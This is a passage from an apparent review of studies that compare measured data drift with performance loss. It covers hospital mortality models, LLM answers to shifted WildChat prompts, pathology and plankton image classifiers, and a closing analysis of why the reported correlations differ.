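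The correlation is even weaker in hospital records. In *The Data Addition Dilemma*, Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) trained a model at each of 12 American hospitals to predict which intensive care patients would die. They tested each model at every other hospital and compared it with the model trained there. The difference between the two is a form of retraining gain. They measured it in AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived.

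Drift was measured by training a classifier to tell two hospitals' records apart, then averaging the probability it gave that the training hospital's records came from that hospital. Over all 132 ordered pairs of hospitals, this score had a correlation of −0.30 with the change in AUC for logistic regression. Hospitals whose records differed more thus tended to supply worse models, but the score explains only 9% of the variation in the AUC change. The p-value of 0.0005 overstates the strength of the evidence, because each hospital appears in 22 of the pairs and the pairs are not independent.

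Random error may also hide part of the relationship. Each test set had 400 patients. At one hospital, only 1.9% of patients died, so a test set would include about eight deaths, far too few to estimate AUC precisely. At that hospital, a model from elsewhere appeared to beat the local one by 0.06 in AUC.

Adding the outcome to the classifier's input changed the correlation only from −0.301 to −0.300. This doesn't show that posterior drift is unimportant here, because the classifier was logistic. It adds up the evidence from each column separately, so it can detect a change in the death rate but mostly can't detect a change in how deaths depend on the other columns. Distances between the hospitals' distributions of age, race and sex, or between the death rates of these groups, had no significant correlation with the change in AUC.

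A weak correlation can still help in choosing which data to add to a training set. When Shen and colleagues added data from other hospitals to the training set of hospital 199, data from the three nearest hospitals by their score raised the AUC of logistic regression from 0.842 to 0.855, and data from the three furthest lowered it to 0.826. They tried this at only two hospitals, and at the other one a neural network improved slightly even with data from the three furthest.

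### User prompts over time and between groups

Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, compared several kinds of shift within one collection of data. They used WildChat, a record of what people asked OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024, and kept about 479,000 English prompts with the first answer to each. They divided these in three ways:

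- by time, into 12 successive periods of equal size, which they call months,
- by user, into eight groups according to how early people started and how often they wrote,
- by place, into nine regions such as Tokyo, Paris and California.

The experiment used 81 models, made by fine-tuning three language models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on each of 27 training sets. In each of 192 settings, a model answered prompts from a later month, a different group or a different place than those in its training data. It was compared with an "oracle", the same base model fine-tuned on data that included the test month, group or place. GPT-4o judged which of the two answered better on 100 prompts per setting.

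The "loss rate" is the share of these comparisons that the first model lost. It resembles a retraining gain because it measures how often a better-matched model would have done better, but it doesn't measure whether the first model's answers became worse. The table gives the averages, with drift measured by MAUVE, where a lower score means a larger difference.

| Kind of shift | Settings | MAUVE | Lost | Won | Tied |
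|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 64 | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 56 | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Place | 72 | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

Random samples from the whole collection had a MAUVE of 0.96, so all three kinds of shift are well beyond chance. As the gap between the training data and the test month grew, MAUVE fell, indicating more drift, and the loss rate rose. For example, a model trained on months 0 to 3 lost 53% of its comparisons in month 7. This relation is between averages for each gap, and drift and loss rate could both rise over time without being closely related at any given gap.

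Across different kinds of shift, larger drifts measured by MAUVE do not consistently go with more frequent losses. User groups differ the least, but models lost performance about twice as often when moved between user groups as when moved between time periods. Places differ far more than user groups, yet models moved between places lost performance at almost the same rate as those moved between user groups.

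The design of the comparison explains at least part of this. In the time settings, the oracle trained on all months up to and including the test month. For a test in month 5, only about a sixth of the oracle's training prompts came from that month, and a model trained on months 0 to 2 had seen half of the same months. In the other settings, the oracle trained only on the test group or place. MAUVE compares the first model's training prompts with the test prompts, but the result also depends on how well the oracle's training prompts match the test prompts. The oracle was much harder to beat for user groups than for time.

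The oracle may also have trained on prompts by the same people who wrote the test prompts. Seegmiller and Preum removed duplicate prompts, but frequent users often reused one template, and an oracle that had seen the template would have an advantage from which we could learn little about the group as a whole. They give a random-sample baseline for MAUVE but not for the loss rate, so we can't tell how often a model would lose to an oracle if there were no shift.

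A model evenly matched with its opponent, with as many ties as in the time settings, would lose about 41% of comparisons. The older models lost 44%, so over a span of about a year the measured disadvantage of old training prompts was small. The paper's summary that moderate shifts go with "large performance drops (73% average loss)" therefore needs some care, because the high average comes from the other two kinds of shift.

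Some results for the places do fit the expected pattern. Prompts from Tokyo and California were unusually similar, with a MAUVE of 0.54, and the model trained on Tokyo prompts lost 77% of its comparisons on Californian prompts, compared with an average of 88%. The three base models gave similar results. But all three are small models from 2024, and each learned from 10,000 prompts or fewer. The leading models of late 2026 are far more capable, and the experiment can't show how much worse they would do under the same shifts.

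### A large shift without a loss

Medical images provide the clearest natural counterexample. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (Guan and Zhou, 2026) tested a model that classifies tissue images as tumour or normal. The model had not been trained on any of the study's data and was never updated. Images from three hospital sites with the same type of scanner served as the reference. Two more sites, each with a different scanner, supplied 20 batches of 5,000 images, half of them showing tumours.

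Guan and Zhou divided each distance by the average distance between a random reference batch and the full reference set, so a value of 25 means a shift 25 times as large as ordinary variation. They also tracked the model's confidence on a scale from 0, when it gives every image a 50% probability of tumour, to 1, when it gives every image a probability of either 0% or 100%.

| | Site 4 | Site 5 |
|---|---|---|
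| MMD and Wasserstein distance, relative to reference | about 25 | about 25 |
| Mahalanobis distance, relative to reference | about 130 | about 270 |
| Change in AUC | −0.23 to −0.25 | +0.03 to +0.06 |
| Change in confidence | −0.05 to −0.06 | +0.09 to +0.12 |

The harmless shift was twice as large as the harmful one by the Mahalanobis distance, which scales differences by how much the features normally vary. A classifier trained to tell old images from new had about twice the AUC it had on reference batches. Since chance level is 0.5, the doubled AUC was close to the maximum of 1 and could hardly have been used to rank the two sites by size of shift.

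The model's probabilities for tumours and normal tissue bunched together near 50% at site 4 but stayed well apart at site 5. Guan and Zhou conclude that confidence follows performance more closely than input drift does, and recommend monitoring both. The study does refute the idea that large shifts always do harm, since one large harmless shift is enough. Its evidence for confidence is much weaker, because it has only two sites, and the 20 batches from each site share a scanner and tissue preparation and so amount to little more than one observation. Monitoring confidence would also miss any posterior drift that leaves the images unchanged.

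Images of lake plankton provide an example of the opposite case, a substantial loss without any obvious change. In *Producing Plankton Classifiers that are Robust to Dataset Shift*, Chen, Kyathanahally and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers on 29,499 images in 35 classes from an underwater camera in a Swiss lake. They then labelled images from ten other days, taken by the same camera at the same depth and position. Those days fell in a gap within the period of the training data, which rules out steady ageing of the equipment as the main cause. One network was right on 92% of the ordinary test images but only 77% of those from the ten days.

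The mix of species differed between the days, so there was label drift. But Chen and colleagues attribute the fall in accuracy mainly to a change in P(X|Y), the way each class looks. For instance, plankton can change shape when food is scarce, and murky water alters every picture. A monitor that tracked only the numbers of each species would have detected the label drift but missed the main cause of the loss. Some of the 15-point fall may also have come from how people assembled the training set rather than from the passage of time, since they can leave out doubtful images that a camera in use will still record.

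### The claim that monitoring metrics correlate weakly with loss

Engineers who monitor models in use have a reputation for distrusting drift metrics. Leest and colleagues write that practitioners rely on measures of feature drift and data quality "despite their weak correlation with actual performance loss". They give no figure for the correlation, but cite their own 2025 work on current practices and gaps in monitoring and a 2024 work by Shankar and colleagues on how engineers put machine learning into operation.

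Both references concern working practice. Engineers' experience is good evidence that alarms often lead to nothing useful, which wastes time and reduces trust, but it differs from a correlation across many shifts of known size. Engineers see the alarms that fired and the failures that somebody noticed, and they may have repaired some faults before these could do harm. In the simulated music service of Leest and colleagues, a failed join that affected many subscribers did little damage, which illustrates the engineers' point. But Leest and colleagues chose and inserted the faults themselves, so the simulation can't show how often large shifts are harmless in real systems.

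The studies above that report correlations across natural shifts found values from about zero to 0.72, depending on the task and the distance. These results give some support to calling the relation "weak", but not to the stronger view that drift metrics and loss are unrelated.

### Why the findings differ

The experiments differ in what they hold constant:

| Study | Shifts compared | What the drift measure covers | What counts as loss | Relation |
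|---|---|---|---|---|
| Webb and colleagues, posterior drift | one kind, set by design | labels given inputs | immediate rise in error | close |
| Xie and colleagues | corruptions of the same images | inputs | error of a fixed model | close in ranking |
| Ramesh Kashyap and colleagues | pairs of text domains | inputs | drop between domains | weak to moderate |
| Shen and colleagues | pairs of hospitals | inputs, with or without labels | gap to a local model | weak |
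| Seegmiller and Preum | time, user groups and places | inputs | defeats by a better-matched model | close over time, broken across kinds |
| Guan and Zhou | two scanners | inputs | change in AUC of a fixed model | reversed for one distance |

Measured drift and loss are most closely related when the shifts are of a single kind and vary only in degree. Combining different kinds of shift can hide a relation that is perfect within each kind. Suppose one kind raises the error rate by 0.2 for each unit of distance, and another raises it by 1. Three shifts of the first kind have distances of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, and three of the second have distances of 0.08, 0.10 and 0.12. For both kinds, the error rate rises by 0.08, 0.10 and 0.12. The correlation between distance and added error is 1 within each kind, but only about 0.23 over all six shifts. A company that monitors one familiar source of drift,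 such as the gradual ageing of its training data, could therefore learn from its own records how much loss a given distance usually brings, but not how much the same distance would bring when a new group of users arrives.

How closely loss follows measured drift also depends on the range of the shifts. Corruptions run from barely visible to severe, and almost any reasonable distance can put such extremes in order. Two hospitals that record the same things about similar patients differ much less, so noise in the measured loss can hide the effect of the drift. In the experiment by Hinder and colleagues, both posterior and covariate drift reduced accuracy, but the experiment compared drift with no drift, so it doesn't show how the loss grows with the distance.

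A measure computed from the data alone has the same value for every model, so it can't explain why, after covariate drift, most trees in the experiment by Webb and colleagues ended up doing better and naive Bayes worse. Among the hospitals, the changes in AUC for an ensemble of decision trees had a correlation of 0.76 with those for logistic regression but only 0.47 with those for a neural network. A distance that tracked the loss of one of these models perfectly would therefore have tracked another's less well. Distances computed on a network's own features, as in the study of corrupted images, depend partly on the model, which may be one reason they did well there.

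Labels help only if the measure uses them to capture the part of the distribution that changed. When Webb and colleagues changed the labels of known combinations, their magnitude measured exactly that change, and error then jumped. The classifier that compared hospitals also had labels but could barely use them. For the plankton, labels from the new days showed that the appearance of the classes had changed, which nobody could have detected from the counts of each species. Most monitors in use have no recent labels, so shifts like those at site 4 and site 5 can look equally alarming until somebody checks a sample of the predictions.
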